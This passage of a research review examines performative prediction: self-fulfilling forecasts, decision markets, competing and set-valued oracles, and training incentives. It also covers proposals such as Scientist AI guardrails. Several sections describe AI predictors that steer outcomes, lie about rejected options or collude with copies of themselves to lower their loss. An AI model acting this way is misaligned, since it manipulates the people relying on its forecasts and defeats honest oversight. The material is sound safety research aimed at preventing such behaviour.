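Even with plenty of money, the manager must sometimes hire the developer who looks worse. At odds of 99 to 1, this lowers the chance of finishing on time from 80 to 79.9 per cent on average. The reduction is small here because A is almost as good as B. But if one option is a dangerous drug, even a 1 per cent chance of using it could be unacceptable.

The manager may also break the promise. If the lottery selects A, the manager can still hire B and has good reason to. Experts who expect this will treat A's probability as zero, so they will again have an incentive to lie. Chen and colleagues admit that a manager's commitment to random hiring is not credible, and think that practical decision markets will probably need a more credible design. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) and *Eliciting Social Knowledge for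 Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) both look for ways to avoid randomising over every action.

Decision makers can limit the harm from random action by ruling out disastrous options before they ask for forecasts. Chen and colleagues' 2014 paper notes that decision makers also don't have to fix the odds in advance, as long as experts trust that every remaining action will have a positive probability and that payments will be scaled to match the odds. The decision maker can therefore wait for the final forecasts and give the worst options the lowest odds, though this makes the possible payments larger.

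Sometimes the decision maker can take two actions at once. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest that someone who asks an oracle which research project to fund could fund both its choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice does. The funder never has to reject the recommended project. But people read the recommendation, so the oracle can still influence the result, and Armstrong and O'Rourke would use this design only with a short list of safe answers.

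### Forecasts of a world without the forecast

In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, Jobst Heitzig objects to counterfactual questions, which ask what would happen if nobody read the oracle's answer. People consult an oracle to inform their decisions. Once they have read the answer, they know that this condition is false, so the answer describes the wrong situation if their reaction affects the outcome.

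In one of Heitzig's examples, a founder asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. The chance is 40 per cent if the oracle gives no answer. But in his model, the founder and her investors react to an announced 40 per cent in a way that lowers the chance to about 31 per cent. A counterfactual oracle would therefore mislead her by about nine percentage points, even though 40 per cent is the correct chance if it gives no answer. In Grunberg and Modigliani's wheat market, the oracle would likewise announce the economist's private prediction, which is wrong once growers read it.

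Erasing a forecast may not even show what would happen if there were no oracle. If commuters get a forecast on 99 mornings out of 100, they may react to its absence on the hundredth, for example by assuming something has gone wrong on the bridge. The oracle would then learn to predict what happens when people expect a forecast and do not get one.

Heitzig's objection is decisive when readers want to know what will happen after they read the answer. Readers who know the response function can correct the answer themselves. For example, someone who knows how the fictional companies respond can read a forecast of 6 and work out that the profit will be 7.8. But this works only if they keep the correction private, because publishing 7.8 would change the profit again.

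### When the unread forecast is the useful one

People who ask for a warning usually want to know what will happen if nobody acts on it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* argues that forecasts of future risks should be self-defeating, because the purpose of a warning is to prevent the harm. If the bridge would jam with probability 0.9 without a forecast, a counterfactual oracle announces 0.9 and everyone stays at home. The forecast is very inaccurate because it prevented the jam. But if the bridge would jam with probability only 0.3, the oracle announces 0.3, everyone drives and the bridge jams. A forecast of what would happen if nobody read it is useful as a warning only when people respond to it sensibly.

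Doctors use risk scores as warnings of this kind. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) discusses a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy involving high blood pressure. Aspirin lowers the risk but carries a slight risk of its own, so doctors give it only to patients who seem likely enough to need it. As the population changes, the hospital has to update the score. If it refits the score to recent patients, those who took aspirin because of a high score will make the risk of pre-eclampsia look lower than it is without aspirin.

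Suppose a group of patients has a 20 per cent risk without aspirin and an 8 per cent risk with it, and doctors prescribe aspirin when the score is above 10 per cent. A score of 20 per cent leads to treatment, so the refitted score is 8 per cent. Doctors then stop prescribing aspirin, and the risk returns to 20 per cent. As in the threshold example, no score matches the risk that follows it. The doctors don't need a matching score, because one that always reports the untreated risk of 20 per cent leads them to prescribe aspirin every time.

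Even when a self-consistent score exists, it can be harmful. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues imagine a patient whose risk of a blood clot is 50 per cent without treatment and 10 per cent with full treatment. The patient's doctor treats more intensively when the score is higher. A score of 30 per cent might lead to a moderate treatment that leaves the risk at 30 per cent. The score would be correct, but the patient would have been better off with a score of 50 per cent and stronger treatment.

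Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose estimating the untreated risk with a holdout set, a random group of patients whose doctors follow ordinary practice without seeing a score. The hospital fits the next score to this group. It cannot use patients who had a score but received no treatment, because doctors chose not to treat them partly on the basis of that score.

Patients in the holdout set may get worse care, but Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that the alternatives can be worse, because an outdated or badly refitted score harms patients throughout the population. They prove that, if the true risks drift gradually and some other conditions hold, the total harm from using holdout sets need only grow in proportion to N^(2/3), where N is the number of patients. A thousand times as many patients would then raise the total harm a hundredfold, so the harm per patient would fall to a tenth. With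 a score that stays biased, the total harm grows in proportion to N, so the harm per patient doesn't fall as N grows.

Even with a perfect estimate of a patient's untreated risk, a doctor does not know how much a treatment would help. A patient with a 20 per cent risk has good reason to take aspirin if it lowers the risk to 8 per cent, but perhaps not if it lowers the risk only to 19 per cent. The doctor also needs a forecast of the risk with treatment, and a holdout set cannot provide one.

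## Removing the choice without randomness: conditional, competing and set-valued forecasts

A forecaster can give a doctor two forecasts of a patient's risk, say 8 per cent with aspirin and 20 per cent without it. Both can stay correct whatever the doctor does after reading them, so the forecaster doesn't have to allow for the doctor's reaction, choose between fixed points or randomise.

### A forecast for each reaction

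*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) studies conditional forecasts, which give a separate probability for each way people might react. Climate scientists make such forecasts when they predict temperatures under several emissions scenarios.

In the paper's epidemic example, a forecaster announces the probability of many Covid-19 cases. If the probability is above 1/2, policy makers impose social distancing and few cases follow. Otherwise they do nothing and many cases follow. As in the threshold example, no single number is correct. But the forecaster can instead announce two forecasts, a probability of 1 without distancing and 0 with it. Policy makers choose the option with the lower forecast, few cases follow, and both forecasts are correct.

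This works because the forecast affects cases only through the policy. Boeken and colleagues call the target forecast-invariant if the forecast doesn't change the probability of the outcome once we know how people reacted. This condition can fail in two ways.

- The forecast may influence the outcome in some other way. If an alarming forecast keeps people at home even without official distancing, the number of cases "without distancing" depends on the forecast. The forecaster could add voluntary caution to the list of reactions, but would then have to observe it.
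- Something unrecorded may influence both the reaction and the outcome. Suppose half of a group of patients are frail, which doctors can see but the records do not show. With aspirin, the risk is 12 per cent for frail patients and 4 per cent for the others. If a low score leads doctors to treat only the frail, the risk among treated patients is 12 per cent. If a high score leads them to treat everyone, it is 8 per cent.

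Boeken and colleagues prove that these conditions are necessary if the forecaster knows only which variables influence which. If a forecast can affect the outcome by another route, then for some possible response no forecast is correct, even for the reactions that occur. They accept that forecast-invariance may be hard to justify in practice. Their theory also requires the reactions to form a list of separate options.

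When the conditions hold, learning is much easier than in earlier sections. A hospital that refitted a single risk score alternated between 20 and 8 per cent. If the hospital also records who took aspirin, and some similar patients took it while others didn't, the data give a risk of 20 per cent for untreated patients and 8 per cent for treated ones whichever score was in use, so one refit is enough to reach a stable result.

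### Why accuracy payments still reward lies

A forecaster who knows the right probabilities may not want to report them, because, as in decision markets, nobody can check a forecast about an option that the decision maker rejected. Suppose option A succeeds with probability 0.5 and option B with probability 0.25, and the decision maker chooses the option with the higher forecast. If the forecaster reports both honestly, the decision maker chooses A and the forecaster's expected squared loss is 0.25. If the forecaster reports 0.2 for A and is honest about B, the decision maker chooses B and the expected loss falls to about 0.19.

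In that case, the forecast for the chosen option is true, but with a different decision rule both forecasts can be false. Suppose the decision maker chooses B only if the forecast for A is at most 0.4 and the forecast for B is at least 0.4. Announcing 0.4 for both leads to B and a loss of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for honest forecasts. Tossing a fair coin between the options a third of the time doesn't remove the incentive to lie, because the loss is then about 0.24 for honest forecasts and about 0.22 for the false ones. Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary scoring rule, apart from trivial ones, rewards correct forecasts under every possible decision rule, even when the target is forecast-invariant.

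One of their remedies is to pay the forecaster according to how well things turn out. If the payment is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the forecaster loses 0.25 on average by steering the decision maker from A to B. But forecasts of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B would earn as much as the true forecasts, because they lead to the same choice. An extra payment for accuracy, always less than 0.25, makes the true forecast for A the only one that earns the most on average, without making it worthwhile to steer towards B. This remedy requires the decision maker to put a value on every outcome and know the smallest difference between the options' average values.

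The second remedy pays only for accuracy. Steering pays because it can lower the unpredictability term, q(1 − q), in the expected squared loss, so Boeken and colleagues propose charging the forecaster only for the squared error, (p − q)². The true probability q is unknown, but if the event happens on a fraction r of n occasions after the same forecast and reaction,

(r − p)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1)

equals the squared error on average. Suppose a road jams on 6 of 10 mornings after a forecast of 0.5. The estimate is 0.01 − 0.24/9, or about −0.017. A single estimate can be negative, but the average over many repetitions is never below zero, and it is zero for a correct forecast.

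In the earlier bank example, this penalty would be zero at each of the three fixed points, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The AI would no longer gain by announcing that a run was certain, but it would also have no reason to prefer 0.1 to 0.9. It could also lie about a rejected option without penalty unless the decision maker sometimes chose that option at random. The method needs at least two outcomes after the same forecast and reaction, so it cannot be used for a single epidemic.

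### Scoring predictors against each other

Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, makes predictors compete, which cancels the unpredictability term after a single outcome. The paper's example is an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 per cent. For one type of patient, the risk is 90 per cent without extra care and 20 per cent with it. No single forecast is correct, and the forecast with the lowest expected loss is exactly 70 per cent, so these patients get no extra care.

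Conditional forecasts do not help if the hospital pays a single predictor for accuracy. Honest forecasts lead to extra care and an expected squared loss of 0.16. If the predictor instead claims that extra care would raise the risk above 90 per cent, the hospital withholds it and the expected loss falls to 0.09.

Suppose instead that two predictors forecast the risk under each option, and each one's score is the other's squared loss minus its own. If their forecasts for the chosen option are f₁ and f₂, and the true risk is q, the first predictor's expected score is

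(f₂ − q)² − (f₁ − q)².

The term q(1 − q) has cancelled. A more predictable outcome helps both predictors equally, so neither gains by making the outcome more or less predictable.

The hospital still needs a rule for conflicting forecasts. In Hudson's main theorem, the hospital considers only the most favourable forecast for each option, which here is the one with the lowest risk of death. The table shows what happens when predictors lie about the patient above.

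| Reports | Hospital's choice | First predictor's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Both honest | Extra care | 0 |
| First claims a 95% risk with care, second honest | Extra care | −0.56 |
| Both claim a 95% risk with care | No extra care | 0 |
| First claims a 10% risk without care, second honest | No extra care | −0.64 |

In the third row, both predictors lie and neither loses, but this is not an equilibrium. If the second predictor switches to the truth, the hospital gives extra care and that predictor gains 0.56. In general, an honest predictor never has a negative expected score, and the scores always add up to zero, so every predictor expects zero in equilibrium. Any set of lies that would change the hospital's choice gives some predictor a way to expect more than zero. Hudson proves that in equilibrium the hospital therefore always chooses its preferred option and receives honest forecasts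 about it. The hospital doesn't have to commit itself to a bad option, as it would in a decision market with random actions.

Hudson also proves that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only rules of this zero-sum form can achieve the result. Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident.

The guarantee is weaker for options that the hospital rejects. In this example, both predictors could announce any risk above 20 per cent for patients without extra care. To expose such a lie, the rival would have to make the hospital withhold care by claiming a risk below 20 per cent, which would be an even bigger error. The hospital therefore learns that extra care is better, but not how much better. It can get honest forecasts about more options by randomising among them and, unlike with Chen and colleagues' method, it can leave out disastrous options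 entirely.

The options also need enough detail. In another of Hudson's examples, a diner asks for forecasts about several restaurants without saying what they would order. A predictor can still influence the order, for instance by forecasting that the diner won't enjoy the meal, so that they choose something cheap. Listing every dish at every restaurant prevents this but makes the list very long. The diner can search it by repeatedly halving it, each time comparing forecasts of what would happen if the search continued within each half, so a thousand options take about ten comparisons.

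### Competition in a simulation

Hudson tested the method in a small simulated world with eight possible actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A neural network with random settings determined the true probability of each outcome. A simulated decision maker with randomly generated preferences received the forecasts and chose an action at random, favouring actions that looked better. Hudson deliberately encouraged steering during training by making each adjustment to the predictor account for how changing its forecasts would affect the decision maker's choice.

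The first experiment compared training a predictor alone with training it in two kinds of competition. In one, the predictor competed with an exact copy of itself, whose forecasts were treated as fixed during training. In the other, two versions of the model competed, each with different parts randomly switched off, so their forecasts differed slightly.

The predictor trained alone became the most accurate about the actions the decision maker chose. Its accuracy averaged over all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and at that point the decision maker's results stopped improving. Hudson explains that steering is self-reinforcing, because the worse a forecast for some action becomes, the more the predictor gains by preventing that action and the less it gains by correcting the forecast. With either kind of competition, both measures of accuracy rose and the decision maker's results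 kept improving. The differences from the predictor trained alone were statistically significant.

The second experiment began with predictors that had already learned to steer. Competition between slightly different versions reduced steering faster and further than removing the reward for it. Competition with an exact copy worked about as well as removing the reward, as expected, since the two methods adjust the predictors in nearly the same way. Hudson suspects that small disagreements help because the more accurate version gains when the decision maker chooses the action on which the versions disagree.

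These experiments show that the incentive works during training even when the training encourages steering, but they do not quite test the main theorem. The simulated decision maker chose by lottery and could pick any action, whereas the theorem is about a decision maker who always takes the best option. The results changed little when only the better half of the actions could be chosen, or when the decision maker averaged the forecasts.

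### Unequal knowledge and collusion

The proofs assume that all the predictors know the true probabilities. Suppose one predictor in the intensive care example knows nothing and always announces 50 per cent, and the hospital averages the two forecasts for each option. If the informed predictor honestly announces 20 per cent with extra care and 90 per cent without, the averages are 35 and 70 per cent. The hospital gives extra care, and the informed predictor beats its rival by (0.5 − 0.2)² = 0.09. If the informed predictor claims a 95 per cent risk with extra care, that average rises to 72.5 per cent. The hospital then withholds extra care, and the informed predictor wins by (0.5 − 0.9)² = 0.16. It again has an incentive to steer the hospital's decision, because its rival's error is larger without extra care.

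Two copies of the same model would know the same things, but they might also coordinate. Collusion can't raise their combined score, which is always zero, but it doesn't lower either copy's score. If both claim that extra care is deadly, each still scores zero, so even a slight shared preference for some outcome could be enough to make them collude. Hudson's argument relies on each predictor treating the other's forecast as fixed and exposing it if it is dishonest. A copy that assumes its twin will make the same forecast expects to score zero no matter what it reports, so competition gives it no reason to be honest. The agents in Meulemans and colleagues' work, which treat their own choices as evidence about similar agents, might reason this way. The simulated training avoided the problem by holding the rival's forecasts fixed, but this doesn't guarantee that a more capable system would reason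 as if they were fixed.

### Reporting a set of probabilities

Conditional forecasts need a list of observable reactions. Without one, an oracle could avoid choosing among fixed points by reporting a set of probabilities. In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig accepts that the oracle influences the outcome, but looks for a rule that leaves the oracle no choice among several consistent answers. Heitzig offers this rule as a way to break ties in the Scientist AI programme, which aims to build AI systems that predict without pursuing goals.

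In the startup example from the previous section, the founder has a 40 per cent chance of success if the oracle gives no answer. If the oracle announces a probability of 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9, that number becomes the actual probability of success. Let f(C) be the probability of success after the oracle announces a set C. We treat announcing the empty set as giving no answer, so f(∅) = 0.4.

A natural first requirement, that f(C) belong to C, still leaves the oracle with a choice. The sets {0.1} and {0.9} both satisfy it and have no member in common, so there is no smallest acceptable set. The whole range from 0 to 1 also satisfies it but gives the founder no information. The requirement also doesn't account for the fact that an investor who hears "0.1 or 0.9" may believe only the second number.

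Heitzig instead requires that

C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

Here C′ is any narrower set that a reader might adopt. Whichever C′ readers adopt, the resulting probability must be in C, and every probability in C must result from some C′. The empty set counts as a possible C′, so every acceptable answer contains 0.4, the probability that would result if no answer were given. This excludes {0.1} and {0.9}.

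### Why a smallest answer exists

Let F(C) be the set of all responses f(C′) to readings C′ of C. An acceptable answer is a fixed point of F, meaning a set for which F(C) = C. Enlarging C can add readings but removes none, so F(C) loses no responses. By the Knaster–Tarski theorem, F therefore has a smallest fixed point if the sets form a complete lattice, in which any collection of sets has a largest set contained in all of them and a smallest set containing all of them.

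The proof is short.

1. Take every set C for which F(C) is contained in C. The full range from 0 to 1 is one, so there is at least one such set.
2. Let L be the overlap of all these sets. Since L is contained in each C, F(L) is contained in F(C), and therefore in C. As this is true of every C, F(L) is contained in L.
3. Applying F again, F(F(L)) is contained in F(L). So F(L) is itself one of the sets in step 1, and L is contained in it.
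4. L and F(L) therefore contain each other, so they are equal. Every other fixed point is among the sets in step 1, so L is the smallest.

Unlike the theorems of Brouwer and Kakutani, this one doesn't require continuity, so a smallest answer exists even if the response jumps.

The oracle can build the answer up from the empty set. It first adds the response to giving no answer, then repeatedly adds the responses to every reading of the set so far. Heitzig works through the startup example assuming that readers respond to the middle of the announced range, but that a wide range unsettles them and pulls the outcome back towards 0.4. The smallest answer then contains the numbers from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus scattered points up to 0.40. It omits 0.8 and 0.9, although either would come true if announced alone. A variant that must include every self-consistent number gives the range from 0.10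 to 0.90. If the oracle announces that range, the chance of success is about 41 per cent.

### From the baseline to an equilibrium

An answer full of gaps is hard to use, so Heitzig also considers an oracle that may report only intervals. Let g(p) be the response to announcing the single number p. The result needs three conditions:

- A higher announced probability never lowers the probability of the event.
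- Small changes in the announced number cause only small changes in the response.
- Announcing a range never leads to a response outside the range of responses to the individual numbers in it.

The smallest interval then runs from the baseline, which is the probability if the oracle gives no answer, to the fixed point reached from it by repeated correction. In the startup example, correction starting from 0.40 gives 0.31, 0.23, 0.17, 0.14 and so on towards 0.10. If readers respond to the middle of a range and aren't unsettled by its width, the oracle reports 0.10 to 0.40. Any acceptable interval must contain the baseline, the response to announcing it, the response to announcing that number and so on, so it must extend to their limit. Because the response never decreases as the announced probability rises, announcing any number between the baseline and the fixed point produces a probability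 that also lies between them.

The method does well in the bank example. If a run has probability 0.2 without a forecast, the interval is 0.1 to 0.2. If depositors respond to its midpoint, 0.15, the probability of a run is about 0.12, compared with about 0.53 under an even lottery over the three fixed points.

### When the set is too wide or does harm

The interval result does not cover self-defeating forecasts, where a higher forecast lowers the probability. The smallest answer still exists, but it may be useless. Suppose the bridge always jams when nobody publishes a forecast, and commuters respond to the middle of any range. The answer must contain 1. Announcing 1 clears the bridge, so the answer must also contain 0, and the only acceptable interval runs from 0 to 1. No single forecast would be correct in this case, but the interval can be wide even when a correct single forecast exists.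 If the probability of a jam is 1 − p after a forecast of p, and 0.9 without a forecast, the oracle reports 0.1 to 0.9, although a forecast of 1/2 would be correct.

A narrow interval can also do harm, even though the oracle doesn't choose the outcome. If a founder and investors respond to the middle of the range, hearing "10 to 40 per cent" reduces their chance of success to 18 per cent, less than half what it would have been without the oracle.

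The rule is also sensitive to the baseline. In the startup example, starting points below 0.8 lead down to 0.1 and those above it lead up to 0.9. A baseline of 0.79 therefore gives an interval from 0.10 to 0.79, while a baseline of 0.81 gives one from 0.81 to 0.90. Heitzig defends leaving out the other fixed points, arguing that someone who honestly starts from the baseline would never reach them. He leaves open whether this rule is better than the variant that includes every self-consistent number, so the designers still have to choose between them.

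The oracle also has to predict how readers would respond to every set it might announce, but the only response it can observe is to the set it does announce. Designers could collect more data by having the oracle announce other sets at random, but many of those sets would not be self-consistent.

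## Whether trained predictors settle on stable forecasts or steer outcomes

Competing predictors and set-valued answers are meant to restrain a forecaster that prefers some outcomes to others. Whether a trained AI would have such preferences depends partly on what its training rewards. Some training methods reward a forecaster only for moving its forecast closer to the truth, while others also reward it for making the event easier to predict.

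### Two gradients for one forecaster

Suppose a forecaster has a single adjustable parameter, the probability p that it announces. Its expected squared loss is, as before,

(p − R(p))² + R(p)(1 − R(p)).

If gradient descent treats the probability of the event as a fixed number that happens to equal R(p), the slope that it follows downhill is

2(p − R(p)).

If the training also counts the effect of p on the event, the slope is

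2(p − R(p)) + R′(p)(1 − 2p).

The first slope is zero only at a fixed point. Programmers call this version a stop-gradient because the software ignores the forecast's effect on the outcome when it computes the slope. The second slope has an extra term that gives the forecaster credit for changing the data. When higher forecasts make the event more likely, this term pushes forecasts away from 1/2, towards 0 or 1.

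The table applies both formulas to the earlier bank example, where the fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. A positive slope makes the forecast fall and a negative one makes it rise.

| Forecast of a run | Slope with the outcome held fixed | Full slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | +0.32 |
| 0.55 | +0.02 | −0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0 | −0.51 |
| 1 | +0.11 | −0.16 |

If training treats the outcome as fixed, a forecast that starts at a 0.55 probability of a bank run drifts down to 0.1, and the bank will probably survive. If training uses the full slope, which includes the forecast's effect on the outcome, the same forecast climbs to 1 and makes a run almost certain.

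In the bridge example, the response is flat on either side of the jump, so the two slopes are the same everywhere except at the jump, and both push the forecast towards 1/2. The choice of training signal matters only where a small change in the forecast changes the probability of the event.

### Which methods hold the outcome fixed

In the simplest kind of online training, a model announces p, observes an outcome y of 1 or 0, and takes a step based on the slope of (p − y)², which is 2(p − y). This slope is calculated with y held fixed, so it omits any influence p had on y. Its average over the possible outcomes is 2(p − R(p)), the stop-gradient version.

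Reinforcement learning usually works differently. The system tries various forecasts and becomes more likely to repeat those that earned high scores. In the bank example, announcing 1 earns the highest average score, so the system learns to announce it without representing the response function. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a system that learns the average score of each possible forecast, then picks the forecast with the highest average, also reaches the performatively optimal forecast. Reinforcement learning on past events doesn't create an incentive to steer outcomes, because the forecasts can't affect what happened.

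They analyse several procedures that do hold the outcome fixed.

- Repeated risk minimisation refits the forecast to the outcomes it produced, like the repeated corrections described earlier. In the bank example, it settles at 0.1 or 0.9, where the slope of the response is below 1, and moves away from 0.6, where the slope is about 1.2.
- Repeated gradient descent takes only a small step each time. It converges from nearby if the strength of the response is below the ratio of the score's smallest curvature to its largest at the fixed point. For a yes-or-no event, this ratio is 1.
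- No-regret learning compares the forecaster with a rival who sees each forecast p before making their own, and can therefore announce R(p). Under squared loss, the forecaster's expected disadvantage in each round is (p − R(p))², so the average regret vanishes only if the average squared error does.
- In an idealised prediction market, many traders contribute to one public forecast. The market's equilibrium forecast is close to a fixed point if each trader has little weight, since a trader who barely moves the forecast also has little influence on the event.

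This definition of regret is stricter than the one behind stable mixtures, where the rival must use the same model in every round. On the bridge, the stricter rival predicts every morning perfectly, while any forecaster has a loss of at least 1/4, so no method can make the regret vanish. Jagadeesan and colleagues used a third definition in 2022, in which rivals are judged on the outcomes that their own forecasts would have caused. Under it, a no-regret learner in the bank example would have to announce that a run was certain. We therefore can't tell from a guarantee of low regret whether a forecaster steers unless we know which data the rival is judged on.

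Oesterheld and colleagues also describe the difference as a game. One player chooses the forecast p to match q, and the other chooses q to match R(p). If they choose simultaneously, the equilibria are the fixed points. If the player choosing p moves first and knows that the other will adapt, that player chooses the performatively optimal forecast.

When training holds the outcome fixed, the fixed point a forecaster reaches depends on where it starts. Oesterheld and colleagues see a safety advantage in this, because the fixed point isn't selected for a purpose. But a forecaster that starts at 0.65 in the bank example settles at 0.9, which is hardly better for depositors than the 0.946 that deliberate steering would produce. Outcomes may also be pushed in the same direction across many questions. For example, a model that learned its initial forecasts from alarmist news reports might start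 too high for many banks at once.

### How selection can restore the incentive

Developers often train several versions of a system and keep the best. Suppose a company trains its forecasters with the outcome held fixed, then lets each version advise a different bank. The versions whose forecasts settle at 0.1 or 0.9 score 0.82 on average, while a faulty version that rounds high forecasts up to 1 scores 0.892. If the company selects the highest-scoring version, it will keep the faulty one, even though no training step rewarded that version for making a bank run more likely.

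*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested whether selection of this kind changes how small learning systems behave. The paper calls an incentive hidden if a learner could improve its performance by changing its future data but behaves as if it could not. The main method of selection was population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing 20 per cent with copies of the best 20 per cent and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate.

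The first test asks a learner to predict two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so zero is the best prediction for both. If the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. Such a prediction raises the expected squared error by at least 0.25 now, but removes the first number's variance from the next round's error. A learner passes if it ignores this opportunity.

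The second test is a prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move. The table shows its reward.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 1/2 more in the current round but reduces the next round's reward by 1. Krueger and colleagues programmed the learner to maximise only its current reward, so it should defect. If it cooperates, it is giving up current reward to increase its future reward.

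Ordinary learners almost always passed both tests. Population-based training changed only the selection and kept the same scores and rewards, but learners trained this way often failed, especially when the population was large and selection was frequent.

Failures occurred even when selection took place after every round, so selection on longer-term rewards can't be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also responds to a correlation, because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round and is benefiting from it. In their example, one of five cooperators switches to defection. It earns 1/2 at first, and the procedure replaces another learner with a copy of it. In the next round, its earlier defection reduces its reward to −1/2, the lowest in the population.

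A further experiment showed that this kind of correlation can mislead a learner even without selection between learners. Q-learning estimates the average reward for each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. If a learner mostly repeats its previous action, it cooperates mainly after cooperating and defects mainly after defecting, so its estimate for cooperating can be as high as its estimate for defecting. In 10 of 30 runs, the learner cooperated most of the time. This result required a particular starting state and one artificial memory of a bad experience with defection, without which the learners always defected.

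### Rotating the learners

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. If a learner makes its environment more favourable, the next learner placed there gets the benefit. Swapping reduced failures in both tests almost to the level of ordinary learners, although populations of ten with selection after every round still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. No Q-learner cooperated most of the time with swapping.

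The remedy did not work in a more realistic simulation, in which a small neural network recommended news to ten types of user. When the network put an article at the top for one type of user, that type became more interested in the article's topic. Users also became more or less likely to return, depending on how much they liked the top article. The network could therefore become more accurate by learning what users wanted, by changing their interests, or by driving away those who were hard to predict.

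Krueger and colleagues compared 20 learners with and without population-based training, in 20 matched trials. Population-based training made the learners more accurate sooner. It also made users' interests change faster and further, and the mix of users change faster. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user usually dominated. Adding context swapping to population-based training had no clear effect on these changes. Krueger and colleagues think context swapping is poorly suited to this setting because the copies of the environment drift apart, so a learner that moves between them faces different users each time.

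Some of the extra change could be a side effect of better recommendations, so Krueger and colleagues also compared learners at the same level of accuracy. Learners under selection caused more change than the others above 60 per cent accuracy, but less at low accuracy. This fits their explanation that only fairly capable learners can exploit the incentive. It is weaker evidence than the two simple tests, where the only reason to depart from the correct answer was to change future data.

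These experiments show that the incentive can return unintentionally, but not how large the effect would be in a language model that publishes forecasts. The learners were tiny, and the tests were designed so that changing the data would benefit them. Hudson's simulated predictors were also small, and their training used the full gradient.

Researchers also can't use a language model's accuracy on questions with settled answers to determine whether it would steer outcomes. Its forecasts can't affect those answers, so a model that would exploit its influence could score the same as one that would not. To measure steering, researchers would need events that respond to the forecasts and some way to tell what would have happened after a different forecast.

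### Separating prediction from the choice of forecast

The Scientist AI programme tries to design the whole system so that it has no incentive to steer outcomes. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes an AI that develops theories to explain its data and uses them to calculate probabilities, without pursuing goals of its own. To prevent self-fulfilling forecasts, it can answer as if it did not exist or had no effect on the world. A second copy of the system can also check whether publishing an answer would have an unacceptable influence, for example on an election, and withhold it if so.

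Like a counterfactual oracle's forecast, an answer about a world without the AI may be wrong once people have read it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* instead has the AI predict the effects of its own announcements. The design treats an announcement as an intervention, meaning a change made to the world from outside. The trained model, called the Predictor, can estimate the probability of a bank run if the system announces 0.1, and again if it announces 0.9. A separate program, the scaffold, looks for a number q that equals the Predictor's probability of the event if the system announces q.

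If there are several such numbers, the scaffold chooses between them by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as which is least likely to lead to a specified harm. A guardrail then compares the risk of publishing the forecast with the risk of giving no answer. Suppose a run has probability 0.2 without a forecast, so the odds are 1 to 4. Announcing 0.6 would multiply the odds by 6, and announcing 0.9 would multiply them by 36, whereas announcing 0.1 would lower them. A guardrail that blocks any forecast that at least doubles the odds would allow only 0.1.

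If no consistent forecast exists, the scaffold can publish the number that comes closest to being consistent. In the bridge example this is 1/2, which differs from the resulting probability of a jam by 1/2. The scaffold has nothing like the lottery at the jump, so it works better when there are several consistent forecasts than when there are none.

### Keeping consequences out of training

The Predictor's target is the probability that Bayes' rule gives each statement after updating a broad set of initial beliefs on a fixed dataset. It learns to forecast the consequences of announcements, but no training signal rewards it for causing one consequence rather than another. One way to arrange this is with two losses. The first trains the model to explain past data, and the second trains its predictions about the future, with a stop-gradient that prevents errors in those predictions from changing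 its explanations of the past.

The rules also forbid developers from choosing between versions by how well their forecasts turned out after deployment. This would rule out the kind of selection that Krueger and colleagues studied, but both the developers and their software have to follow the rule. A company that drops its less accurate forecasting products and builds on the most accurate one is selecting by consequences, even if every training run uses fixed data.

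The paper expresses neutrality about consequences as a symmetry. In its example, a counter moves one step left or right each turn, and the probability of a step to the right equals the announced forecast, as long as the forecast is from 1/4 to 3/4. Every forecast in that range is therefore correct, so a forecaster could keep the counter near +10 without making a false forecast, by announcing 3/4 whenever the counter was below +10 and 1/4 whenever it was above.

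Left and right are interchangeable in this example, so a neutral forecaster must treat them alike. If it announces 3/4 at position +5, it must announce 1/4 at −5, and at 0 it must announce 1/2. It therefore can't steer towards +10 from both sides, but it could still steer towards 0, because a pull towards the centre is symmetric. The protection also depends on how many such symmetries exist, and there is none between a bank's collapse and its survival. According to the paper, neutrality would be hard to verify by observing a system's answers.

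### How likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor

Even a neutral training process might produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. The paper's main theorem limits the probability of this to

C × R.

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar losses, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The theorem follows in a few lines once we assume that C is finite, so the argument depends on whether both numbers are small. Neither can be calculated directly in practice, according to the paper.

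The case for a small R is that serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In an example about a mental-health chatbot, the guardrail would have to misjudge 100 exchanges with each of 100 users. If each error had a probability of 1 per cent and the errors were independent, the probability of all 10,000 occurring would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The paper presents this only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. But the probability is so small mainly because the example does assume it, and a single hidden goal inside the model could produce all the errors together. The reply is that nothing in neutral training favours such a goal, which is plausible but untested.

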